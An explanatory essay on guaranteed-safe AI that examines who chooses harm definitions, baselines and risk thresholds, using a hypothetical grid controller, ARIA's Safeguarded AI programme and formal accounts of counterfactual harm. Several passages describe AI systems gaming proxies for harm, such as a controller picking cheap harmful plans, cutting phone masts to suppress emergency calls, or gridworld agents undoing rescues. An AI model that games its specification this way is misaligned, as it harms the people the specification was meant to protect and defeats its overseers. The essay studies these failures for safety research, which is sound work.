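# Who decides what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable in guaranteed-safe AI

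## What a safety guarantee consists of and where people must choose

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of designs for AI systems that carry a mathematical guarantee about their effects on the world. Before such a system acts, its developers must prove that it will stay within a written statement of acceptable behaviour, or reliably bound the probability that it won't. The name comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It covers several research agendas that already existed.

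AI developers mostly rely on testing, which can find faults but cannot show that none remain. According to the paper, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. The paper favours the approach of civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. A figure like that also allows a society to demand a definite level of safety from developers. Someone must then choose the figure and decide what counts as a failure, though the second decision is easy for a bridge.

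### The three components

A guarantee of this kind needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For each state of the world and each action, it gives the probabilities of what happens next. Modellers are often unsure of those probabilities, so a world model may contain a set of probability distributions instead of one. This matters most for human behaviour, which nobody can predict closely. Modellers can list a range of ways people might behave and ask for a guarantee that holds for all of them.

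The safety specification is the formal statement of which effects are acceptable, often with an upper limit on the probability of unacceptable ones. Unlike a reward that an AI system is trained to maximise, a specification can be satisfied completely, after which the system has no reason to push further. Engineers routinely write specifications for narrow machines, such as that a robot must not collide with anything or that a drone must stay inside a safe region. Specifications are much harder to write for systems that operate in open-ended settings. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice, where the harm depends on facts about the user's life that no rule about the chatbot's words could cover.

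The verifier checks that the system meets the specification within the world model. The strongest verifiers produce a proof short enough for a person to read, while weaker ones compute an upper limit on the probability of failure. On the paper's scale of eleven levels of verification, only the top three give strong guarantees, and ordinary testing ranks near the bottom.

Dalrymple and colleagues set three conditions in their Definition 3.1. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee, the world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification, and the specification "encodes societal risk criteria, which should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". Because deliberation is only the ideal, a developer who picked the criteria alone would arguably still meet the definition. The more formal version in the paper's appendix doesn't mention deliberation. It requires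 the verifier's result to lie in "some permissible set", with no condition on who draws up the set. The specification also determines what the world model should cover, so if nobody has listed spoiled insulin among the harms of a power cut, the modellers don't have to include refrigerators.

### The form of the guarantee

The definition allows several kinds of guarantee. The plainest looks like this:

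Pr(H | π, e) ≤ ε, for every e in E

π (pi) is the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions based on everything it has observed and done so far. An environment, e, is a complete probabilistic account of how the world responds to those actions, and E is the set of all environments the world model allows. H is the set of courses of events in which harm occurs. The harm predicate is the part of the specification that classifies courses of events as harmful or harmless. Pr(H | π, e) is the probability of harm when the system follows policy π in environment e. The risk threshold, ε (epsilon), is the highest probability of harm that the specification allows.

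The inequality means that the probability of harm under this policy is at most ε, whichever of the modelled environments is the real one. The verifier must prove the inequality. People must supply H, E and ε beforehand, and a proof is equally valid whether they choose wisely or foolishly.

### A grid for one million people

In a hypothetical case, an AI controller runs the electricity grid for a region of one million people. Two thousand of them depend on medical equipment at home, such as ventilators and oxygen concentrators. The controller adjusts the grid every five minutes and is allowed to cut power to districts to prevent a general blackout.

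One evening a storm damages a main line. The controller can cut off a district of 100,000 people for two hours, which will certainly save the rest of the grid. Or it can wait, with a 5 per cent chance that the whole region loses power for twelve hours. Many elderly people live in the district, and 800 of the 2,000 equipment users are there. The expected losses of supply are:

| | Cut off the district | Wait |
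|---|---|---|
| All inhabitants | 200,000 person-hours | 600,000 person-hours |
| Equipment users only | 1,600 person-hours | 1,200 person-hours |

Nobody need dispute the arithmetic, and it does not settle what the controller should do.

Someone must define harm. Person-hours without power are easy to count, but a two-hour outage may not affect someone with a charged battery and may kill a neighbour whose battery has failed. A specification could count deaths, injuries, hours of lost supply, ruined food or fear, and each choice gives a different H.

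Defining harm also requires a baseline, an alternative course of events to compare the outcome with. Both a cut and a blackout leave people worse off than an evening of normal supply would. But if the baseline is what would have happened had the controller done nothing, waiting can never count as harm, even if the whole region loses power.

People must also choose how to combine the harms. The cut is better by three to one in the top row of the table, and waiting is better in the bottom row. Whoever writes the specification could treat the safety of equipment users as a hard constraint, a limit that no benefit to others can justify exceeding. Or they could give each harm a weight and add them up. The two options then break even when an hour without power counts about 1,000 times as much for an equipment user as for anyone else. The controller should cut off the district if the weight is 100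 and wait if it is 10,000, and measuring the grid cannot show which weight is right.

A threshold can rule out every available option. Suppose that harm means any equipment user losing power. Cutting off the district is then certain to lead to harm, and waiting has a 5 per cent chance of doing so. If the specification limits the probability of harm in such a storm to 1 per cent, neither option passes, and somebody has to relax the limit, redefine harm or build a better grid. A threshold also needs an exposure unit, such as a decision, an hour, a person or a year. For a controller that acts every five minutes, and so makes 105,120 decisions a year, a limit of one in a million per decision allows roughly a 10 per cent chance of harm in a year. A limit of one in a million per year is about a hundred thousand times stricter.

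All these figures depend on the 5 per cent, which is an estimate. One team of engineers might put the chance of a general blackout at 1 per cent and another at 10 per cent. On the lower estimate, the expected harm from waiting is 120,000 person-hours, less than the harm from the cut; on the higher one, it is 1.2 million. A guarantee for every environment in E has to hold on the most pessimistic estimate included in E. Someone must decide which estimates are too pessimistic to include, and whether the worst case should govern the decision at all.

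The last question is who makes these choices. The grid company, its regulator, the 900,000 people whom a cut would protect and the 100,000 who would lose power to protect them all have an interest in the choices, and the equipment users in the district could die from the cut. Dalrymple and colleagues propose collective deliberation, but their definition does not specify who should take part or what should happen when the participants disagree.

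### The Safeguarded AI programme

The most direct attempt to put the approach into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which supports high-risk research with public money. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, was also a lead author of the paper that named the field. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) originally planned to have advanced AI help build a "gatekeeper", which would let an autonomous system operate only within agreed specifications and with a checkable proof. One proposed demonstration was balancing electricity grids. As a sample specification, Dalrymple suggested limiting the probability that someone suffers harm they would have avoided if the AI had done nothing. Dalrymple also warned that successfully developing a way to make AI systems obey arbitrary specifications would be risky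 if those specifications "may not be adequately informed by all affected stakeholders", and therefore reserved part of the programme for social scientists.

The programme changed its plans in November 2025. ARIA had invited bids, due by 1 October, for a single £18 million grant for machine-learning research, but then cancelled the award. Dalrymple's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the leading AI models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA later also dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page of June 2026, and Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director. Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million into open-source tools that AI agents can use to write and check formal proofs. The plan starts with cybersecurity and keeps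 energy grids as a possible later use. Ammann no longer counts on timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers. According to the programme's *Safeguarded AI* page, in November 2026 ARIA was still taking applications from cybersecurity teams and had not announced the first winners.

The turn to software has not removed the human choices. "Specifications reflect choices about, for example, acceptable risk levels", Ammann writes, and asks how to make those choices legitimate in the eyes of the people they affect. Ammann also expects the specifications to matter more as proofs get cheaper. Verifying the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. If AI agents can do such work quickly, and a simple program can check their proofs, then human scrutiny can concentrate on the specification and the assumptions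 around it. I find no reason to doubt that part of the argument, since a

 flawless proof of the wrong specification protects nobody.

### Value judgments and technical errors

A specification can be wrong because of a technical error or a value judgment, and the two call for different remedies. A technical error is a failure to carry out an aim that the people concerned already share, so they all have a reason to correct it once someone points it out. A value judgment is a choice about what is good, bad, fair or acceptable, and two people who agree on every fact and make no mistakes in reasoning can still choose differently.

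ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the £20 million call for cybersecurity proposals, deals with technical errors. The agency notes that formal verification removes bugs only relative to a specification, and that the specification may be incomplete or the list of possible attacks too short. ARIA therefore wants to pay an independent team to attack each verified system. If the attackers break in by a route the builders overlooked, nobody disputes that the builders made a mistake. A wrong figure for the capacity of a power line is the same sort of error. But a team of attackers could not discover whether an equipment user's hour should count 100 or 10,000 times as much as a neighbour's.

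Errors in the world model can add far more risk than a carefully chosen threshold allows. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most δ (delta) at each step, a policy proved to comply in the model over n steps will comply in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If δ is one in a million for each of the grid controller's 105,120 yearly steps, that lower bound is about 90 per cent. A promise that the yearly chance of harm is at most one in a million would then mean little until the engineers improved the model. Improving it is a technical task, but how much model error to accept in the meantime is a value judgment.

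The same formula can contain either kind of fault. Suppose a grid specification counts hours of lost supply but doesn't mention medical equipment. The people who wrote it may have forgotten about those who depend on such equipment, or they may have considered a register of these users and rejected it as too intrusive. An auditor would need a record of their reasons to know whether to report a mistake or question a decision.

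Stand-ins for harm cause similar trouble. If specification writers count only cuts of an hour or longer, because short ones seldom hurt anyone, a controller could meet the specification by repeatedly cutting off the same district for 59 minutes. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of this pattern, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure that tracks harm well in normal conditions may stop doing so once a system optimises against it. Writers who wanted to prevent injuries would recognise the 59-minute cuts as a technical error. They would find it harder to handle the borderline cases that Dalrymple and colleagues also mention, where people disagree about whether anyone was harmed. More data will not settle those cases, and whoever writes the harm predicate must still decide whether each one counts as harm.

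## Defining harm in a form a machine can check

A harm predicate must return yes or no for every course of events in the world model, including those its writers didn't imagine. In ordinary speech, people can leave unclear cases undecided. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate, and the main ways of making it precise give different answers to the same case.

Suppose the grid controller cuts off the district, and a man there dies because his ventilator's battery has failed. A minute after the cut, a tree falls across the district's only supply line. If the controller had left the district connected, the tree would have cut the power and the man would have died anyway. Did the controller harm him?

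Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would bring if developers managed to build it. The grid examples here are hypothetical.

| Level | Kind of specification | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The controller has only its ordinary goals |
| 1 | Human judges follow their intuitions | A panel watches the controller and says whether it seems safe |
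| 2 | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets | "Do not endanger residents" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few simple properties | No equipment user loses power for over 30 minutes |
| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks stand for some human concepts | A network decides who counts as "seriously hurt" |
| 5 | Formal rules that AI writes in parts and people audit | Engineers check each AI-written clause about outages |
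| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A full definition of harm to any resident |
| 7 | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts | The same, for every wish of every resident |

The ranking does not depend on whose idea of harm goes into the specification. This omission matters most at Level 7, because a million residents want incompatible things from their grid, and someone has to choose between them before anyone can write a single formula.

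### Lists of forbidden events

The simplest harm predicate is a list. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives one in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The safety case defines unacceptable harm as a loss of more than 10 million dollars, any death, or more than one casualty, over the lifetime of the products made with the agent.

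An auditor could check each item against accounts and accident reports, but each also involves a value judgment. Under this definition, one casualty is tolerable but two are not, and a loss of 9 million dollars is tolerable whether it falls on an insurer or a thousand households. The safety case covers three months of the agent's use, but it counts harm for as long as the products remain in service. If RobotCorp stopped counting after three months, the same agent would look much safer.

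People also disagree about which kinds of loss belong on such a list. According to Habli's *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025), safety engineers traditionally counted damage to physical health and then to property, and more recently added psychological health and the environment. Some writers on AI would add discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy and threats to democratic institutions. Habli wants engineers to consider these wherever an AI system could cause them, and warns against safety measures that unjustly limit personal freedom. A controller that prevented blackouts by rationing every home's electricity might pass a check that covers only deaths and injuries, yet greatly restrict people's freedom. The same check would miss the loss of dignity a wheelchair user may feel if neighbours have to carry them downstairs during a power cut.

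A list also needs a rule about causes. Several people die every day in a region of one million, so a predicate that counted every death would be true daily, whatever the controller did. The RobotCorp safety case sorts harms by cause and assigns those with several causes to the dominant one, but it reports that this rule has not yet been tested on mixed cases. The man with the ventilator is a mixed case, and it is hard to say whether the cut or the tree was the dominant cause.

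### Harm as an undefined event

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, leave the definition to somebody else. They write harm as H = 1, an event that either happens or doesn't, and work on bounding its probability, whatever it may be. In their simplest setting the calculation amounts to this:

P(H = 1 | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × P(H = 1 | s′)

To calculate the probability that taking action a in state s leads to harm, one multiplies the probability of reaching each possible next state s′ by the probability that s′ counts as harmful, then adds the results. The second probability contains the whole definition of harm. It could come from a fixed list of harmful states, or from a language model that has absorbed human preferences and judges each state, perhaps unreliably.

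This is useful because the mathematics stays valid when people change their minds about harm. But whoever supplies the last factor has to make the value judgments, and Bengio and colleagues leave to future work the process that would generate information about harm. In the simple setting, two histories that end in the same state get the same verdict, so the man's death is judged the same way whether a controller or a tree cut his power. The more general version lets the probability of harm depend on the whole theory of how the world works, which allows definitions that compare what happened with what might have happened.

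### Harm as being worse off

The most widely accepted philosophical definition is the counterfactual comparative account. An action harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the account into a formula, which for a finite number of outcomes reads:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

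Here a is the action taken, y is the outcome that followed, and x is the context, meaning relevant facts that the action could not affect. The default action, ā, serves as the baseline, and Y(ā) is the outcome it would have produced. The sum runs over all possible values of Y(ā), written y′. U is utility, a number for how well off the person is.

The first factor is the probability that the default would have led to y′, given what actually happened. The second is how much worse off the person is than they would have been with y′. If they are better off, "max" replaces the negative number with zero, so gains in some possible cases cannot cancel losses in others. The total, h, is the counterfactual harm. Before acting, one can estimate it by averaging h over the action's possible outcomes.

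Someone has to choose U and the default ā. U determines whose interests count, which losses matter and for how long. Richens and colleagues leave the default to the practitioner and treat it as part of the question, since a medicine may be harmless compared with a placebo and harmful compared with a better medicine. Doing nothing is only one possible default. If the default on the grid is to leave the district connected, the controller did not harm the man on the ventilator, because he would have died either way.

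The authors' main example concerns a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 per cent, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both therefore save 80 per cent:

Treatment 1: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8
Treatment 2: 0.8

Nobody who dies after Treatment 1 would have lived without it, so its expected harm is zero. Treatment 2 kills 20 per cent of patients, half of whom would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. According to the paper, doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1, but a rule based only on recovery rates would rank the two treatments equally.

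Richens and colleagues build that preference into a decision rule by maximising U − λh, where λ (lambda) measures aversion to causing harm. Any positive λ favours Treatment 1. If Treatment 2 improved to cure 85 per cent of patients and kill 15 per cent, the rule would favour it unless λ exceeded two-thirds. Somebody would then have to decide how averse to harm doctors should be.

They also tried the penalty on a model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, based on data from randomised trials. The best dose was 19.3 milligrams a day without a penalty and 17.3 with λ at 100. Near the top of the range, small gains in benefit came with large increases in harm, so a somewhat lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90 per cent while giving up only 2 per cent of the drug's effect. However, utility in this experiment meant only relief of symptoms, so "harm" meant having worse symptoms than without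 the drug. Side effects, which many patients would think of first, did not count.

The formula also requires knowledge that experiments cannot supply, since nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Trials of the two treatments would show that half of patients recover untreated and 80 per cent recover on either treatment. Those figures are compatible with a harm rate anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent for each treatment. Richens and colleagues get 0 and 10 per cent by adding assumptions about how the treatments work, for instance that an allergy to Treatment 2 is unrelated to natural resistance to the disease. A verifier therefore cannot calculate counterfactual harm from a world model that gives only the probability of each outcome for each action. Modellers must also add assumptions about what would have happened to the same person under a different action.

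Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that comparisons of this kind can also go round in a circle. They invent three options for patients with latent tuberculosis and score the outcomes from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

| Option | Outcomes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent disease (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get extensively resistant disease (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
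| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get disease that resists weak drugs (3), 1/6 recover fully (6) | 3.5 |

Suppose doctors switch to a new option whenever it makes at least as many patients better off as worse off. They would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then from strong to weak antibiotics. At least two-thirds of patients would then be worse off than with no treatment, even though each switch met the rule.

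This objection has less force against the formula of Richens and colleagues, which measures the size of losses. With one fixed default, the formula gives every option a single number, so the options cannot be ranked in a circle. A circle can still arise if a regulator counts the people harmed instead of the size of their losses, and makes each newly approved treatment the default for judging the next. The example also depends on its one-year period, because latent tuberculosis gets a fairly good score of 4 even though it may turn into active disease later.

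Sawant and Stensrud prefer an "interventionist" definition, under which a treatment is harmful only if its average utility is lower than standard care's. Ordinary trials can measure these averages, and no circle can arise. But Treatments 1 and 2 are again equal under this definition, so it misses the difference that Richens and colleagues set out to capture.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the comparison to each individual. When one action does better than another on average, its "harm rate" is the share of people who still do worse, and its "harm value" is their expected loss. In the grid example, cutting off the district gives people more hours of supply on average than waiting. Its harm rate is 9.5 per cent, because waiting would have given the district's 100,000 people a 95 per cent chance of keeping their power.

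### Harm as falling below a default

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, reach the opposite verdict on the man with the ventilator. They start with a causal model, which is a set of variables and equations showing how each variable depends on others. They add a function u, which gives every outcome a utility from 0 to 1, and a default utility d, the level that counts as normal or expected in the circumstances. An event X = x, such as the controller cutting off the district, harms a person if it meets two conditions:

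H1: u(o) < d
H2: X = x rather than X = x′ caused o rather than o′, for some x′ and o′ with u(o) < u(o′)

Here o is the actual outcome, x′ is an alternative event, such as leaving the district connected, and o′ is a better outcome. H1 requires that o leaves the person worse off than the default. H2 requires that the event caused o instead of o′.

An event counts as having caused an outcome if it meets three conditions. The event and the outcome must both have happened. The event must contain no superfluous parts. Finally, for some set of other variables, W, changing x to x′ while holding W at its actual values must change the outcome to o′. If W is empty, this means checking what would have happened without the event.

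In the man's case, W contains one variable, whether the tree interrupted a live supply. It didn't, because the line was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the cut, the man keeps his power and lives. The cut therefore caused his death, and it harmed him if survival is the default.

The default utility deals with withheld benefits. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case in which Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so H2 holds. But Robin had no reason to expect them, so the default is to have none, H1 fails, and Batman has done no harm. If Robin were Batman's long-serving caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default would arguably include them, and keeping them would be harmful. Similarly, if the grid company left its mobile generator in the depot while an equipment user's battery ran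 down, whether that was harm would depend on what the company had promised or usually did. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing a default and regard the room for disagreement as a strength of their definition.

They add a third condition for what they call strict harm:

H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″)

Here o″ is the outcome that really would have followed from x′, with nothing held fixed. The condition excuses actions that prevented something worse. In the paper's example, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him more. The manufacturer can say that this was harm but not strict harm. Bob replies that the car should have sounded an alert, which would have let him escape uninjured. If Bob is right and the model includes "alert Bob" among the car's options, the car did strict harm, so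 the verdict depends partly on which options the modeller listed.

A companion paper by the same authors measures how much harm an event does. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, define the amount as:

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

The amount of harm is the gap between the actual outcome and either the default or the alternative outcome, whichever is worse. If there are several alternatives, the amount of harm is the largest of these gaps.

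Changing the default utility against which harm is measured can reverse a decision, even when the medical facts stay the same. In one example from the paper, medication would keep a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5. Surgery would cure the patient completely, with a utility of 1, but carries a small probability p of death, with a utility of 0. If the default is full health, medication causes a harm of 0.5 and surgery has an expected harm of only p, so the doctor should operate. If the patient has grown used to the medication and the default is 0.5, medication causes no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.5p, so the doctor should not operate.

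The two teams also disagree about the two treatments:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover | 80% | 80% |
| Harm, Richens and colleagues | 0% | 10% |
| Harm, Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

Beckers and colleagues take a cure as the default outcome and compare each treatment with every available alternative. Treatment 2 causes all the deaths that follow it, even among patients whom the disease would have killed. Of the 20 per cent who die after Treatment 1, Treatment 2 would have saved 80 per cent, so the harm of Treatment 1 is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If Treatment 2 became unavailable, that harm would fall to zero, although Treatment 1 would still cure the same people. Richens and colleagues object that medicine normally judges a drug's harm against a placebo, not against the best possible treatment for each patient. Because the measure depends on the available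 alternatives, developers of guaranteed-safe AI could also be tempted to make a controller look less harmful by leaving a safer option out of the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Halpern, call the causal definition an appealing starting point for safety specifications, but say that implementing it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge". For simplicity, the appendix to their paper replaces the full definition of causation with the but-for test. A developer who copied that simplified version would again get cases like the ventilator wrong, and the man's death would count as no harm.

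The full version is hard to compute. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an event harmed someone is at least as hard as the hardest problems in NP, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. They expect that real models will usually be small enough to search completely. Richens and colleagues reply that even their own drug model can't be searched this way, because doses and symptoms vary continuously and so their values can't all be listed.

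### Whether harm can be defined at all

The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, thinks it is a mistake to search for a definition of harm. He calls harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposes replacing it with more coherent notions. Two problems seem especially serious to him. One is pre-emption, where an event causes a loss that something else was about to cause anyway. In Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The heart attack left Batman no worse off than he would have been without it, yet it surely harmed him. The other problem is how to distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them.

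Beckers and colleagues answer that philosophers have been using crude methods. Researchers on causation had already learned to handle pre-emption, and the default utility accounts for withheld benefits. But solving pre-emption by holding certain facts fixed causes problems in other cases. Richens and colleagues imagine a soldier drowning in a river, whose officer decides not to attempt a rescue. An enemy sniper then shoots the soldier. Had the officer attempted a rescue, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead. If one holds fixed the fact that the second sniper did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the causal definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier, even though in reality no rescue could have worked.

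Richens and colleagues handle pre-emption differently, by counting harm only along chosen causal paths. If one ignores the cut's effect on whether the tree interrupts the supply, the controller did harm the man. But someone must choose the paths, and Beckers and colleagues complain that this gives the modeller too much freedom. Richens and colleagues give two cases that show why a formula could not make the choice. In one, Alice steals one dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing two. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. The causal equations are identical, but intuitively Alice harmed Bob in the first case and not in the second. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no single answer to whether Alice harmed Bob, because there are different types of harm.

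That concedes much of Bradley's point. Both teams can define harm precisely, but neither has found one definition that fits every intuition, and for the same treatment one team finds no harm while the other finds 16 per cent. This is less damaging for people who write specifications than for philosophers, because specification writers can stipulate one meaning for a particular purpose, as laws do, and use another elsewhere. When a controller plans power cuts, it makes sense to ignore losses that would have happened anyway, since the cuts then fall on districts that were about to lose power. But when a court considers compensation for the man's family, few people would accept the falling tree as an excuse.

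### Learned concepts of harm

Developers who cannot write a definition might train a neural network to recognise harm from examples. At Level 4 of the scale, the network's classifications can replace H, the set of harmful courses of events, in the guarantee. The verifier then proves something about those classifications, which may not match what people mean by harm. The value judgments come from the training examples and the people who labelled them. If those people never considered home ventilators, the network may have learned nothing useful about the man's death. The network also contains no readable rule about falling trees that a critic could dispute.

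Dalrymple and colleagues list several difficulties with learning values from human behaviour. Even unlimited data often fit several sets of values equally well. The results depend heavily on assumptions about how people's choices reflect their preferences, and humans usually cannot interpret the learned model. They suggest using several specifications at once and having AI systems search for cases where two candidate specifications conflict. Such a search might have found the ventilator case before the storm.

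A developer could instead measure harm using the AI system's internal model of the world. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines a "causal harm gap" as the expected harm of a decision compared with a baseline decision that turned out harmless, calculated within that model. If the model wrongly represents every ventilator battery as charged, cutting off the district involves no expected harm to the man. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a similar rule, that a chatbot must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, and point out that nobody can yet reliably extract beliefs from black-box systems.

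### Why proxies fail under optimisation

In practice, most specifications will use a proxy for harm, like the one-hour minimum that excluded the 59-minute cuts. Goodhart's law applies to every such proxy, including learned ones, because an optimising system favours actions that score well on the proxy, even when they cause harm the proxy misses.

Suppose the controller can choose among 10,000 switching plans, of which 1,000 would hurt somebody. A proxy correctly rejects 99 per cent of the harmful plans and accepts all the harmless ones. That leaves 9,010 acceptable plans, of which 10 are harmful. If the controller picked one at random, the chance of harm would be about one in 900. But the controller is also designed to save money, and protecting people costs money. If the 10 harmful plans are the cheapest, the controller will choose one of them every time, even though the proxy is as accurate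 as before. A more capable controller can consider millions of plans, which may include more harmful ones that the proxy wrongly accepts.

The controller's actions can also change the measurement. If the specification counts emergency calls from equipment users, a plan that cuts power to the mobile-phone masts will produce very few calls. More generally, Bengio and colleagues divide the state of the world into the part that determines harm and everything else, and note that a system might reach unusual states in which harm is "recorded" as not having occurred, even though it has.

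Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to withstand a system that plans well. As an alternative, they suggest conservative rules. These rule out harm without describing it exactly, but they also forbid many harmless actions. For example, a rule that no equipment user may ever face a risk of losing power would leave a controller little to exploit, but on the evening of the storm it would forbid both cutting off the district and waiting.

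## Harm the system causes and harm it fails to prevent

A specification that ignores losses which would have happened anyway can also ignore losses that the system could have prevented. This is true of the sample specification in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024). Slightly simplified, it reads:

Pr(∃v: Harmed(v, AIController, ω) ∧ ¬Harmed(v, DoNothing, ω)) < 10⁻⁴

Here ω (omega) stands for everything the modellers don't know, such as where a storm will strike and which batteries are flat. For each possible ω, the world model runs twice, once with the AI controller and once with a controller that does nothing. ∃v means "there is at least one person v", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The formula therefore limits the probability that anyone suffers harm they would have escaped if the AI had done nothing. The sample limit is one in 10,000. Ammann's 2026 thesis keeps the comparison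 with doing nothing.

Comparing what happens with what would have happened if the system had done nothing has a sensible purpose, since a grid controller shouldn't fail its specification because of a heart attack it had nothing to do with. But if the controller does nothing, the two runs are identical, so nobody can be harmed in only one of them. The probability that the controller causes harm is then exactly zero, which makes inaction harmless under this definition.

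### The blackout calculation

On another stormy evening, the grid has a 10 per cent chance of a general blackout, which would kill 200 people. If the controller does nothing, the expected number of deaths is 0.1 × 200 = 20. Cutting off one district removes the risk but kills one resident, who would also have died in a blackout.

There is a 90 per cent chance that no blackout was coming and that this resident would have lived. Measured against doing nothing, the cut therefore has a counterfactual harm of 0.9 deaths, while doing nothing has a counterfactual harm of 0. With a limit of 0.1 deaths, a verifier would reject the cut and certify doing nothing, which has 20 expected deaths.

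The calculation does not include the number of people saved. If a blackout would kill 200,000 people instead of 200, the cut still scores 0.9. The controller could make the cut only once a blackout was at least 90 per cent likely, when doing nothing would mean 180 or more expected deaths even in the 200-death case. Under ARIA's limit, a blackout would have to be more than 99.99 per cent likely. ARIA's formula also leaves out how many people the system harms. It limits the chance of at least one victim, so a given chance of harming one person and the same chance of harming a thousand get the same result.

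This was only a sample, however, and ARIA also wanted groups of stakeholders to decide whether to deploy each system and to make sure that its expected benefits exceeded its risks. No such group would approve a controller that never did anything. But that decision concerns the system as a whole, and a useful controller could still be required to do nothing on the one evening when acting would save 19 lives on average. The emphasis on harm done by the system was also deliberate. In his revised thesis, Dalrymple calls for specifications that focus particularly on harm that might come from within the system itself.

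### Inaction from the start or at each step

Researchers who study side effects have run into the same problem. A side effect is damage that an AI system does on the way to its goal because nobody told it not to, such as breaking a vase that stands in its path. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, discourage such damage by subtracting a penalty from the system's reward:

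r − β × d(s, s′)

The task reward is r, the actual state of the world is s, and the baseline state is s′. The distance between the two states is d, and β (beta) sets how much that distance matters. The researchers tried several baselines in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares.

One gridworld is a sushi restaurant where a customer is about to eat a dish from a conveyor belt. If the baseline is the state in which the system started, an eaten dish counts as damage. With this baseline and two of the three distance measures, the system took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. An electricity grid controller with the same baseline might try to stop people from switching on their ovens.

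Comparing the world with a baseline in which the system never acted solves that problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But this baseline causes another problem in a second gridworld, where the system earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt that is carrying it to destruction. The vase would have broken without the system, so an unbroken vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. With several of the penalties, the system collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

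ARIA's formula also compares the controller with one that does nothing from the start. It doesn't penalize saving people, so the controller has no reason to undo a rescue, but the formula stops protecting the people rescued. Suppose the world model covers a year, and the controller prevents a blackout in January that would have killed a woman on a ventilator. If it carelessly cuts off her power in June and she dies, her death doesn't count as harm, because in the do-nothing run she died in January. The formula is too strict for a single storm, but over a year it could excuse almost anything, because a grid that nobody controlled would probably collapse in the first days.

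*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Under this comparison, a system that rescues the vase is penalized only once and has no reason to break it afterwards. But the comparison can miss delayed effects. If a system drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the system did nothing. Both teams therefore also simulate what would follow if the system did nothing after each action.

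*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that this repair is incomplete, using the example of a system that has to go to a shop. If the system leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. It incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once it is outside, the vase would break if it did nothing, so it has no incentive to go back and prevent the damage. Similarly, a grid controller that diverted power through a line that would overheat in 20 minutes would have no reason to divert it again. Krakovna and several of the same colleagues had favoured the step-by-step baseline in 2018, but in 2020 they recommended inaction from the start.

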